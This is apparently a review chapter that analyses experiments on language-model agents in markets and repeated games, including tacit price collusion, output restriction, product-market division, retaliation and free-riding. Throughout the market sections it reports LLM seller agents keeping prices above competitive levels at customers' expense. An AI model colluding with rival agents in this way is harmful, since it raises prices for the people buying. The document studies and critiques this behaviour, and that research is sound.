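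The theory makes several strong assumptions. It considers only two sellers and two prices, and the sellers' prompts contain no market history. The provider must see both sellers' prices and profits and use them to retrain the model's pricing advice. Sellers may sometimes override the advice, but this lowers the effective fidelity. The theory also assumes that both sellers face the same mode, a temporary leaning towards high or low prices, in the same round. Separate calls to a model share its weights, but they need not share this leaning unless something in both prompts, such as the same news about demand, causes it.

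Cao and Hu simulated their own equations and did not test a language model. Their mechanism also cannot explain the results of Fish and colleagues, who excluded their agents' queries from training and gave each agent its own market history. A shared prior could still explain those results without retraining, because both sellers used the same model. Mixing models is one way to test this. In simulated markets with five buyers and five sellers, *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers based on different models were not always less prone to collude than sellers based on the same model. Sellers can therefore collude without sharing a model, although different models may have learned similar business advice from similar texts.

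### Changing the opponent in a quantity market

A direct way to separate poor optimisation from strategy is to keep the agent the same and change its opponent. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, did this in a market where each firm chooses how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering its own costs. The agents did not know the formulas behind the market. Each saw its own past decisions, costs and profits, along with the price and total output, so in a two-firm market it could work out its rival's output.

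| GPT-4's opponent | Number of runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A program that always plays its Nash actions | 3 | GPT-4 reached its own Nash actions in every run, after 30 periods on average |
| A program that plays its best reply to the last period | 3 | The price, output and investment reached Nash levels in every run |
| Another GPT-4 agent | 9 | Output fell to as little as half the Nash level, and average prices were 10 to over 80 percent above Nash |

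With two GPT-4 agents, the price exceeded twice the Nash price in some periods. The paper's abstract gives this as up to 200 percent above Nash, but the results support about 200 percent of Nash, which is 100 percent above it. Profits were also generally above the Nash level, though the agents did not always share the gains equally.

GPT-4's result against the fixed opponent is better evidence against poor optimisation than a monopoly test, because the model found the right output with a competitor in the market. The result also rules out a fixed habit of producing too little. But GPT-4 Turbo reached the Nash actions against the fixed opponent in only one of three runs, and GPT-4o in two of three.

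Two GPT-4 agents face a harder learning problem than one agent with a predictable opponent, because each has to learn while the other keeps changing. This might explain why they failed to settle at the Nash equilibrium, but it does not easily explain why average prices ended up above the Nash level in all nine runs. Random mistakes should also have led to too much output, and so to prices below that level, in some runs.

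Deshpande and Jacobson offer two further arguments that the restraint was deliberate. The first is that the agents invested close to the optimal amount while producing far less than the Nash quantity, which suggests they could optimise. But the best investment was always the maximum allowed, whatever the rival did, so choosing it was much easier than choosing an output. The second is that if both firms had switched to best replies at any point in the experiment, they would have reached Nash in about three rounds. This calculation uses the true profit formula, which the agents did not have, so it is weak evidence of what they could work out.

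The result against the best-reply program also fits poorly with the idea that the agent plans ahead. In the b = 15 market, an agent that knows its rival always best-replies can produce 7.5 units. The rival then cuts back to 3.75, and the agent earns 28.125 per round instead of the Nash profit of 25. Deshpande and Jacobson's market has a different demand curve, so the gain there may be smaller. Still, an agent that settles at Nash against such an opponent may be responding to recent results without planning how to influence its rival.

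In a market with five firms of different sizes, all run by GPT-4 agents, average prices were 12 to 32 percent above the Nash price across three runs. The four larger firms produced less than their Nash quantities. The smallest, with a Nash market share of 5 percent, produced more than its Nash quantity and in some periods earned over twice its Nash profit. Deshpande and Jacobson interpret this as free-riding, since a small firm can expand without lowering the price much. A simple shared preference for low output does not easily explain this pattern, but a shared tendency towards the same moderate quantity could, if that quantity was above the smallest firm's Nash quantity and below those of the other firms.

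When best-reply programs replaced the agents of the two largest firms, prices fell almost to the Nash equilibrium level, and the remaining agents' output also moved closer to its equilibrium level. The agents therefore adjusted to their competitors' behavior, as the two-firm results also suggest.

### Dividing the market by product

Firms can also avoid competition by dividing products between them. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two firms that could both make products A and B. The price of each product was 100 minus half its total output. In the main version, one firm could make A for 40 and B for 50, and the other had the opposite costs. The firms played 50 rounds without knowing how many there would be, and saw their own results and market shares for the last 15 rounds.

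| Outcome per firm | Cheaper product | Other product | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 46.7 units | 26.7 units | 1,444 |
| Full market division | 60 units | 0 units | 1,800 |
| Best one-round deviation from division | 60 units | 20 units | 2,000 |

Lin and colleagues measured market division with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. The index is 1 if one firm makes all of a product and 0.5 if two firms split it equally. It is already 0.54 at the Nash equilibrium in this market, because each firm makes more of its cheaper product. They measured harm to customers with consumer surplus, the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they paid. Full division reduces consumer surplus to 67 percent of its Nash level.

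In a representative run with GPT-4.1, the index reached 1 for both products and consumer surplus fell to about 73 percent. Many of the six models divided the market, but only a few also restricted output enough to harm customers. The index needs to be read together with consumer surplus, because some specialisation is efficient when each firm can make one product more cheaply.

Lin and colleagues think the agents were acting strategically when they stayed out of markets they had left, because re-entering would have earned them more in the short run. Some agents wrote about the danger of retaliation, which supports this reading. However, entering the rival's market would have raised a firm's profit by only 200, or 11 percent, while costing the rival 600. An agent might have failed to notice such a small gain. At the product costs in the experiment, a discount factor of 0.36 is also enough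 to sustain market division, compared with 0.69 if both products cost 50. At least one agent, a Claude 3.7 Sonnet, planned to return to a market it had left, according to its notes in the appendix.

The prompt is a more serious problem because it told the agents that producing very little or none of one product might be justified if this earned more, especially when that product was expensive to make. This comes close to describing market division, and each agent could follow the suggestion by looking at its own costs without considering its rival.

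Versions with smaller cost differences are more informative because the hint gives less guidance on which product to drop. GPT-4.1 still divided the market in a run with costs of 49 and 50. With equal costs, the hint doesn't favour either product, so agents that divide the market have to respond to each other to avoid choosing the same one. But a few rounds of low profits could push one of them out of a product without any fear of retaliation. Removing the hint would test whether the division depends on it, and forcing a firm to re-enter for one round would test whether the other retaliates.

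Lin and colleagues also varied temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and found market division at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. Cao and Hu expect high temperatures to lower output fidelity and so protect competition. Lin and colleagues' result doesn't refute that theory, because their agents saw market histories and used a model that was not retrained, but it doesn't support the idea that more randomness would be enough to prevent collusion.

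### How far the evidence shows strategy

The experiments show that language-model agents often charge more or produce less than in the Nash equilibrium, and that this is not simply a fixed habit. GPT-4 changed its output when its opponent changed, and its prices when its notes or its rival's prompt changed. Bichler and colleagues found that prices fell when agents could no longer see their rival's price, which also suggests that the behavior is not fixed.

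The evidence for a full reward-punishment strategy is weaker. Implantation supports one part of it, the fear of a price war. The strategy also requires agents to respond to a price cut strongly enough to make it unprofitable, and then to forgive it. In the price-setting experiments, the measured responses were too weak to make a cut unprofitable. The clearest sign of both retaliation and forgiveness among language-model agents comes from the forced deviation in Yao and colleagues' Cournot game, but this was a single detailed run, and the prompt may have encouraged reciprocity.

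The most plausible reading of the GPT-4 results is therefore that the agents were partly strategic. They took their rivals into account and avoided price wars, but missed profitable deviations that a fully rational player would have found. How long their high prices would last against other sellers depends on whether they are mainly strategic or mainly cautious. Agents that punish effectively can keep prices high even when a rival looks for chances to undercut them, but merely cautious agents lose profits to such a rival, as the profit-oriented agents did when they met exploratory ones.

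## Testing cooperation and coordination outside markets

Returning a partner's restraint helps two farmers who share a pasture and harms nobody, but when the headphone sellers do it, their customers pay higher prices. Games without customers can show whether language models bring similar dispositions to both settings.

### Why GPT-4 did not forgive

The best-known early tests are in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, a 2023 preprint that a journal published in 2025. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. The players were told the game would last ten rounds.

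GPT-4 played against other language models and a few simple programs. One program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in the rest, earning 90 points to the program's 10. If it had forgiven the defection and kept cooperating, it would have earned 72 points and the program 82. Refusing to forgive therefore earned GPT-4 18 more points but reduced the pair's total by 54, from 154 to 100.

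The detailed scores show that GPT-4 never defected against a player that always cooperated, so the researchers' description of this behaviour as selfish seems too broad. Two copies of GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds, although either could have gained 2 points by defecting in the last one. A player with a grim trigger strategy behaves the same way if it doesn't plan for the end of the game.

In Fish and colleagues' market experiment, GPT-4 sellers punished much more mildly, answering a rival's 10-cent price cut with a cut of about 1 cent. The prompts differed, so the comparison is loose, but a model that punishes harshly in a game with two actions evidently need not do so in a market where sellers can choose any price.

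Renaming the options, changing the units and lengthening the game made little difference. In the preprint of *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, GPT-4 defected in every round when the researchers told it in advance that its partner would defect once and then cooperate. But it started cooperating again in round 3 when they mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, which gave it a reason to treat the defection as an accident.

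### Predicting the other player first

In the battle of the sexes, as in the example of the two friends' evenings out, the players earned 10 and 7 points for meeting and nothing otherwise. The researchers paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two events, as people often do. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the two met in only five rounds out of ten. GPT-4 earned 50 points, when following the alternation would have earned it 85, and its partner also earned less than it could have.

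GPT-4 had recognised the pattern but failed to act on it. When the researchers asked it to predict its partner's next choice, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5, and from round 3 when it was only observing a game between two others. Sobotka and colleagues later examined the internal workings of models that similarly failed to act on information they had.

The researchers then had GPT-4 predict the partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought. GPT-4 began to alternate in round 5, and the pair met in 80 percent of rounds instead of 50. When the two players' roles were exchanged, the prediction step did not help GPT-4, and the pair met in only 30 percent of rounds.

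The prediction step also helped in games with people. In an experiment with 195 participants, those whose GPT-4 opponent used it coordinated more often in the battle of the sexes and scored higher. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation became slightly more common, but participants' scores did not clearly change.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023 or earlier and had to name an option without first reasoning in writing.

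### Tournaments with later models

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament, which tit-for-tat won. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models against 240 strategies from that tournament and later work. Each player earned 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other player 0. Games either lasted 50 rounds, which the players knew, or had a 5 percent chance of ending after each round. Grim trigger, which defects forever after the other player's first defection, can sustain cooperation with these payoffs if the chance of another round is at least one half. In the second version, that chance was 95 percent.

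The models usually settled into cooperation with cooperative strategies and moved towards defection against hostile ones. Singh and colleagues report that the models did at least as well as the best classical strategies. The prompt called the game an iterated prisoner's dilemma, which weakens this result as evidence of strategic skill because a model can recall textbook advice about that game. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* avoided this problem by calling the options J and F. The main text of Singh and colleagues' paper also does not say which models were tested.

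The comparison with people is even harder to use because the paper's claims don't match its results table. Ten people and the best model each faced an opponent that changed its strategy during the game. In the table, the model adapted in 3.7 rounds and the people in 5.4, but the paper's list of contributions says that models adapt worse than humans. The conclusion says that people cooperated more in the long run, but in the table they cooperated less than the model after the switch, at 62 percent compared with 67 percent.

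Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran evolutionary tournaments, in which strategies that score well become more common in the next phase. They varied the probability that a game would end after each round, which made memorised answers less useful. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all survived. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was ruinous, and Anthropic's Claude was the quickest to restore cooperation after a defection.

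### Twenty-five models and a known last round

Those styles did not last. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. Ten were cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. The options had neutral names, and the models saw the full history and, in most games, were told there would be ten rounds.

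Average cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. It also changed so much between versions that a finding about one is a poor guide to its successor. It fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o mini to 6 percent for GPT-5 mini, and rose from 8 to 57 percent over three generations of Google's Flash models. Some OpenAI models had become the least cooperative of all within about a year of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, though the larger GPT-5.4 still cooperated 48 percent of the time.

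The averages exaggerate the differences because the models did not face the same opponents. Nine frontier models played only against fixed programs, once in each condition, while the 16 smaller models also played each other. When Claude Opus 4.6 responded to an opponent's move, the opponent had just cooperated 72 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for GPT-5 Nano. If Opus had responded to each type of move as it did before but faced the mix of moves Nano faced, it would have cooperated only about 32 percent of the time. This correction is probably too large, since some of Nano's opponents defected because Nano did. Comparing how models respond to the same move is safer. The table gives cooperation rates in percent for five models.

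| Model | After the other cooperated | After the other defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Even the most cooperative models rarely cooperated straight after a defection. Affonso classes the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders, similar to grim trigger, because they did so less than 3 percent of the time. But this measure can't distinguish grim trigger from tit-for-tat, which also never cooperates straight after a defection. The two strategies differ in whether a player returns to cooperation once the other player has. GPT-4.1 also cooperated less than 3 percent of the time after a defection, yet Affonso places it with the reciprocators. The older test, in which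 the partner defects only once, measures forgiveness more directly.

The difference is clearer in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of the games in round 9 but in none in round 10, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6's rate barely changed. People in comparable experiments cooperate in about 10 to 20 percent of final rounds. The Gemini agents in Yao and colleagues' Cournot game also became more selfish as a known end approached.

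Affonso suggests that cooperation is a goal in itself for such Claude models, but acknowledges that they may not apply backward induction to these games. The second explanation is enough to account for the results, because a model that repeats its partner's last move without considering how many rounds remain would cooperate about as often in round 10 as in round 9. The pattern does not hold for every Claude model, since Sonnet 4.5's cooperation drops sharply.

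The two least cooperative models in Affonso's comparison, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, also acted as sellers in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*. The GPT-5 nano agents mostly charged the competitive price, and by default the GPT-5 mini agents did too. The lack of reciprocity that would make them poor partners in sharing a pasture benefited customers in this market. But GPT-5 mini colluded once it had a tit-for-tat record and an instruction to predict its rival, so its low cooperation rate does not guarantee low prices.

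### Reasoning models and shared funds

A public goods game extends the conflict in a two-player prisoner's dilemma to a group. Several studies of public goods games found that models trained to reason at length cooperated less. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o cooperated in 95 percent of prisoner's dilemmas and 96 percent of public goods games, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cooperated in 16 and 20 percent, respectively.

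Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied repeated play with penalties and rewards. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent joined one of two groups and chose how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's fund. The fund grew by 60 percent, and the members shared it equally. An agent that contributes cᵢ tokens in a group of N earns

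πᵢ = 20 − cᵢ + 1.6 Σⱼ cⱼ / N

from this stage. If all seven agents are in one group, a contributed token returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the contributor, so a selfish agent contributes nothing.

Members of one group received another 20 tokens that they could use to reward or punish each other. A reward cost one token and gave the recipient one. A punishment cost one token and took three from the recipient. If everyone in this group contributed everything, each agent ended the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributed, rewarded or punished.

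| Player | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 70.5% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% |
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% in the final rounds |

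Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model. Groups of o1-mini agents earned about 40 tokens per agent per round, no more than they would have earned by all contributing nothing, while GPT-4o agents earned 48. One o1-mini agent explained that the others had been contributing around 10 tokens, so contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

It is less clear that reasoning itself caused the gap that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found. o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, although the highest setting was run only once. Affonso's data offer a closer comparison, with two models tested with reasoning on and off. Cooperation changed from 39.8 to 39.3 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 28.5 to 26.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap may therefore come from how OpenAI trained its early reasoning models, and it is not good evidence that switching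 on reasoning will make an agent selfish.

Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation varied greatly between games. It was the most generous contributor here, but it cooperated in only 20 percent of Affonso's cooperation games, and more often after a defection than after cooperation. Sanctions may partly explain the difference, since a Llama agent wrote that a high contribution might influence how others assigned rewards and punishments.

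All the models rewarded more often than they punished, whereas people in the earlier experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. A reward moves a token from one member to another without reducing the group's total, while a punishment removes four tokens from the group. However, rewards may not deter an agent that persistently contributes nothing.

### A game that one attack ends

In all the games so far, a player can respond to a betrayal in the next round. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) removes that possibility. In each period, two agents choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. An agent does best by attacking while the other does nothing. Mutual restraint comes second, mutual attack third, and being attacked while doing nothing last. The game had at most ten periods, but the agents didn't know how many there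 would be.

Chupilkin ran 80 games in each of four conditions, 20 for each of four models.

| Condition | Games that ended in an attack | Share of agents that attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 49% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% | 62% |
| Two agents, known length of ten periods | 100% | 83% |
| Two agents that could send public messages | 42.5% | 26% |

The last column is calculated from Chupilkin's counts of how many agents attacked in each game. Adding a third agent makes an attack more likely even if the agents behave as before, because one more agent might attack. The column shows that individual agents also attacked more often.

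The models differed greatly in how often their games ended in an attack. Across the four conditions, 96 percent of GPT-5 games did. Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked in two-agent games of unknown length, with or without messages, but every Sonnet game of known length ended in an attack.

Chupilkin attributes the attacks in games of known length to backward induction, and several agents wrote out that argument. Whether it is correct depends on the payoffs, but the prompt ranked the outcomes without giving numbers. Suppose the agents receive the headphone payoffs in every period, with 10 for mutual restraint, 14 for a lone attack and 6 for a mutual attack. In period 9, attacking a peaceful rival earns 14 and ends the game. Waiting earns 16 in total even if both attack in period 10, so peace can last until that final period. This reason for waiting does not exist in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma,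 because play continues after a defection. If instead only the final outcome counts, each agent wants to attack first, and the agents' argument holds.

With payoffs in every period, the game is closer to a coordination problem, because each agent does best by matching the other's choice to attack or hold back. An agent may attack only because it doubts that the other will hold back, as when GPT-5 wrote that attacking would avoid the worst payoff.

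The timing of the attacks limits what the experiment can show about learning. With two agents and an unknown length, 51 of the 52 attacks came in the first period, before there was any history. In the condition with messages, 33 of the 34 attacks came in the first period, before agents could read each other's messages. The drop from 65 to 42.5 percent must therefore come mostly from agents knowing that messages were possible.

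### How a large group agrees on a name

Models differ much less in two-player coordination than in cooperation. In Affonso's coordination games, all 25 models had coordination rates between 62 and 85 percent. Getting a large group to agree is a harder problem when no agent can see the whole group.

Researchers study coordination with the naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name for the same object from a list. They gain if the names match and lose if they don't. Every name works equally well as long as everyone uses it. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of language-model agents play this game. Each agent saw only the results of its own past pairings, yet each group settled on a single name. The groups settled on some names more often than others, even when individual agents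 had no preference between them at the start.

A simple model illustrates how this can happen. Suppose 60 percent of a large group say A and 40 percent say B, and each agent adopts the name that most of its last three partners used. The chance that at least two out of three partners said A is

3 × 0.6² − 2 × 0.6³ = 0.648.

The share of A therefore rises to about 65 percent, and repeating the calculation gives 72, then 80, then 90 percent. Small differences grow because each agent's few memories are a sample of the whole group. If the group starts at exactly 50 percent, chance decides which name wins.

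Ashery and colleagues also found that a committed minority that always uses another name can overturn an established convention. In the simple model, the minority has to exceed one ninth of the group, or about 11 percent. More of the flexible agents then switch each round until all have, whereas with a smaller minority most keep the old name. If agents instead follow the majority of their last five partners, the threshold rises to about 17 percent, because a longer memory makes it less likely that most of the partners an agent remembers are committed. The thresholds for language models may differ, since a model may give recent pairings more weight or favour certain names.

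Sellers who want to collude also have to coordinate, for instance on which price counts as normal. The naming game suggests that they might find such a convention without seeing the whole market. However, a seller can profit by undercutting an agreed price, whereas nobody in the naming game gains by using a different name from everyone else, so the result does not explain why sellers would keep to a common price.

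### Cooperation across generations

Agents that keep meeting strangers and can gain by being selfish need information that the naming game does not provide. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studies this situation in a donor game, where one agent decides how much to give to another and the recipient gains more than the donor loses. The recipient usually cannot repay the donor, but a later donor can see how the recipient treated others and give accordingly. The most successful agents pass on their strategies to the next generation.

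Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became the most cooperative, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Claude agents did even better when they could spend resources to punish others, but the other two models did not benefit. Results varied between runs of the same model, so early chance events seem to have shaped which norms a group developed. GPT-4o came last here, but *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, which used a different game, found that it cooperated at high rates.

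The donor game depends on records of who gave. Suppose the donor loses 1 point by giving and the recipient gains 2, and donors refuse to give to anyone they know to have refused the last request. An agent that refuses keeps 1 point but later loses 2q points on average, where q is the chance that its next donor knows about the refusal. Giving is therefore worthwhile only if q is at least one half, so an agent that nobody can identify has no selfish reason to give.

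### Where others' records matter

Most of the two-player results do not require a separate record of the other player's moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, as in the two-seller headphone market, an agent can work out its partner's move from its own points. In the conflict game, agents saw only their own earlier choices and notes, but they could infer from reaching a second period that nobody had attacked. Reciprocity in these games depends on having a history, but hiding the partner's moves would remove little information.

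*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a design that withholds more information from the models. They play 100 rounds against either the same opponent or changing opponents, without a history of how each opponent has behaved. But changing opponents also alters the incentives, since an agent has less reason to cooperate with a partner it will not meet again.

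In larger groups, the information agents need depends on their task. Donors in Vallinder and Hughes's game need to know how a particular stranger behaved. Members of a group with sanctions need to see who contributed what in the current round so that they can choose whom to reward or punish. Agents in the naming game need neither, because each can learn which name is common from its own pairings.

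In the public goods experiment, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues showed each agent the others' past choices and payoffs but changed their identifiers every round. An agent could imitate someone who had contributed nothing and done well, but it could not follow one player's record over several rounds. This may favour free-riding, since contributors cannot build a lasting reputation, but the study did not test fixed identifiers. Ilami and Heydari's qwen agents, which could not sanction each other, contributed less when they could see individual contributions. Running both games with totals only, with anonymous individual records and with lasting identities would show whether agents use the extra detail to copy free-riders or to hold them to account.

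## Changing the number and mix of agents, and letting them talk

Most of the market experiments so far paired two copies of the same agent and gave them no way to exchange messages. Rival firms are likely to use different models and instructions and have access to different data. Keppo and colleagues varied such conditions one at a time and concluded that collusion between language-model agents is fragile. Mixing different agents often lowered prices in their experiments, but prices usually stayed above the competitive level. Part of the remaining gap may not have been due to collusion.

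### Unequal patience and unequal data in theory

In their model, two sellers use grim trigger and can charge either a collusive price or the Nash price. Collusion lasts only if both discount factors reach the critical value, so whether it lasts depends on the less patient seller. In the headphone market, where the critical value is 0.5, sellers with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.6 can collude even though they differ. A seller with a discount factor of 0 would undercut any partner.

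Unequal data enters the model through ρ, the probability that a seller notices its rival's price cut. With C, D and N again standing for the profits from colluding, deviating and the Nash equilibrium, a seller keeps its price high if

δ ≥ (D − C)/[D − C + ρ(C − N)],

where ρ belongs to its rival. With the headphone payoffs, the threshold is 0.5 if the rival notices every cut, 0.67 if it notices half of them and 0.91 if it notices one in ten. The seller with good data is the one that needs extra patience, because its own cuts may go unseen. Unlike in Green and Porter's theory, weak demand never causes a false alarm.

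The agents in the experiments had a discount factor of 0.95. At that value, a rival that noticed only about 5 percent of price cuts would deter cheating in the headphone market. The theory therefore predicts that collusion will break down only if one seller notices almost none of the other's price cuts.

### Ten conditions with ten runs each

The agents ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter open-weight reasoning model, and competed in the standard logit market. Each agent normally saw its own prices, sales and profits and its rivals' prices for the last 100 rounds, along with its previous pricing plan. It was not given the demand formula. Patient agents had a discount factor of 0.95 in their prompt, and impatient agents had one of 0.

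Keppo and colleagues ran each condition ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. They stopped a run early if all the sellers' prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds in a row. Two impatient agents met this criterion at the Nash price, so meeting it does not show that sellers are colluding.

| Sellers | Average round in which runs stopped | Average price | Reported increase over 1.47 |
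|---|---|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | 159 | 1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient agents | 195 | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 141 | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one without its rival's prices | 151 | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one on a 14-billion-parameter model | 458 | 1.78 | 21% |
| One patient agent, one fixed Q-learning program | No agreement | 1.51 | 2% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program still learning | No agreement | 1.58 | 8% |
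| Three patient agents | 208 | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 542 | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | No agreement | 1.51 | 3% |

Prices varied little between runs of the same condition, so ten runs are enough to establish most of these differences for this model and prompt. In the three rows without agreement, the price is the lowest that any seller charged in round 1,000, averaged over the runs. This understates what customers of the other sellers paid, so these rows are not fully comparable with the others.

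Even the high price that two patient agents reached has more than one possible cause. A monopolist with a single product would charge about 1.80 in this market, and when the researchers gave the model that monopoly, it settled at 1.82. The two patient agents also ended at 1.80. They may have colluded, or the model may drift towards that price whenever it is prompted to be patient. Keppo and colleagues say they did not try to identify the mechanism, and they did not force any price cuts, which could have revealed it.

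### Why the mixed pairs stayed above Nash

The increase of 10 percent for a patient agent paired with an impatient one is about halfway between the 0 percent for two impatient agents and the 22 percent for two patient ones. Keppo and colleagues argue that the difference in patience itself disrupts coordination, but replacing a patient agent with an impatient one would reduce the increase this much even if the difference did not matter. A better test would compare the mixed pair with two agents that share a moderate discount factor.

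The mixed pair could also have reached its prices without any threats, through what economists call price leadership. A seller that knows its rival always plays its best reply earns the most by charging 1.64. The rival's best reply is then about 1.55, so both prices end up above Nash. This works even if the follower cares only about today's profit. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the patient agent charged 1.65, almost exactly the leader's best price, and the impatient one charged 1.60.

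Something similar happened when one agent could not see its rival's prices. In the run described, the informed agent tried raising its price, but the other kept its price at 1.60. The informed agent then settled at 1.55, close to its best reply of 1.53. In the model, missing data prevents collusion because the informed seller can cheat unnoticed. Here the attempt seems to have failed at an earlier stage, because the uninformed agent never saw the price increase. Since demand was constant, it could have inferred something from its own sales, but apparently did not.

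### Different algorithms and different model sizes

Keppo and colleagues mixed algorithms by pairing a language-model agent with a Q-learning program. The program had first trained against another Q-learning program until their preferred prices had not changed for 100,000 periods. Once paired with the agent, it kept learning in one condition and used a fixed Q-table in the other. The language-model agent often wrote that it was holding its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the program's price kept jumping and the agent eventually cut its own.

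The researchers think this happens because the program cannot interpret the agent's signals, but an unfamiliar partner could explain it just as well. Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain of trained Q-learning programs collapsed when they faced new opponents, even though the opponents used the same algorithm. Their programs also needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle on a strategy, so a limit of 1,000 rounds gave the learning program little chance to adapt. Pairing two Q-learning programs from separate training runs under the same limit would show how much of the effect comes from mixing algorithms.

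Pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not disrupt collusion, although the pair took more than twice as long to agree. Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as a leader and the smaller as a follower. In the first 344 rounds of one run, the larger model changed its price 48 times and the smaller 83 times, and the larger wrote about avoiding price wars 97 times. By the end, however, the smaller model was charging 1.80, and the larger was undercutting it at 1.75 and earning about 15 percent more. This resembles the anchor-and-harvest pattern in Bichler and colleagues' mixed markets, with the smaller model as the anchor. Both models belong to the same family, so the result is weak evidence about rivals that buy from different developers.

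### A second model and a different conclusion

Keppo and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average. The price fell to 2.00 when one agent was impatient and to 2.09 when one could not see its rival's prices. The researchers take this as confirmation that differences between agents weaken collusion.

The patient pair had priced above the joint optimum, so mixing the agents lowered prices but moved the sellers closer to the monopoly outcome. Customers still paid more than a monopolist would have charged. If both sellers charged the average price in each condition, the profit gain would be about 96 percent with one impatient agent and 83 percent with one uninformed agent, compared with 15 percent for the patient pair.

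Fish and colleagues' finding that prices stay high when sellers differ is compatible with Keppo and colleagues' results. Fish and colleagues compared prices in unequal markets with the Nash price, while Keppo and colleagues compared them with prices in equal markets. Prices can be lower in unequal markets than in equal ones and still be above Nash.

Fish and colleagues changed product quality, added random demand and mixed two prompts, but both agents still saw each other's prices and aimed for long-run profit. Keppo and colleagues kept the basic prompt and removed one of these two supports for collusion at a time. They also ended most runs after 100 rounds of similar prices, so they could not observe whether an agreement would have lasted, whereas Fish and colleagues ran every market for 300 periods.

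### From two sellers to five

The reported price increases for three, four and five sellers are measured against the two-seller Nash price, so the table recalculates them with the correct benchmarks for each number of sellers. The last column shows how far the price had moved from the Nash price (0 percent) toward the joint optimum (100 percent).

| Sellers | Nash price | Joint-optimum price | Observed price | Increase over Nash | Distance covered |
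|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.473 | 1.925 | 1.80 | 22% | 73% |
| Three | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% | 100% |
| Four | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% | 42% |
| Five | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% | 26% |

Three sellers did better than two and reached the joint optimum. Keppo and colleagues do not explain this improvement, noting only that three agents can still agree, sometimes at higher prices, and take slightly longer to do so. Collusion weakens with four and five sellers but does not disappear.

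The joint optimum is higher with three sellers because customers have more products to choose from and are less likely to buy nothing. That explains why three agents could profitably charge 2.00, but not why they came closer to their optimum than two agents did. It may have helped that 2.00 is a round number. One agent wrote that 2.00 was optimal because it matched its competitors' price, and a round price is an obvious one for three sellers to settle on. Multiplying all money amounts by 3.2, as Fish and colleagues did in some of their runs, would test this explanation by moving the joint optimum to 6.40. Agents that had found the most profitable price would charge 6.40, while agents that prefer round numbers might choose 6.00 or 6.50.

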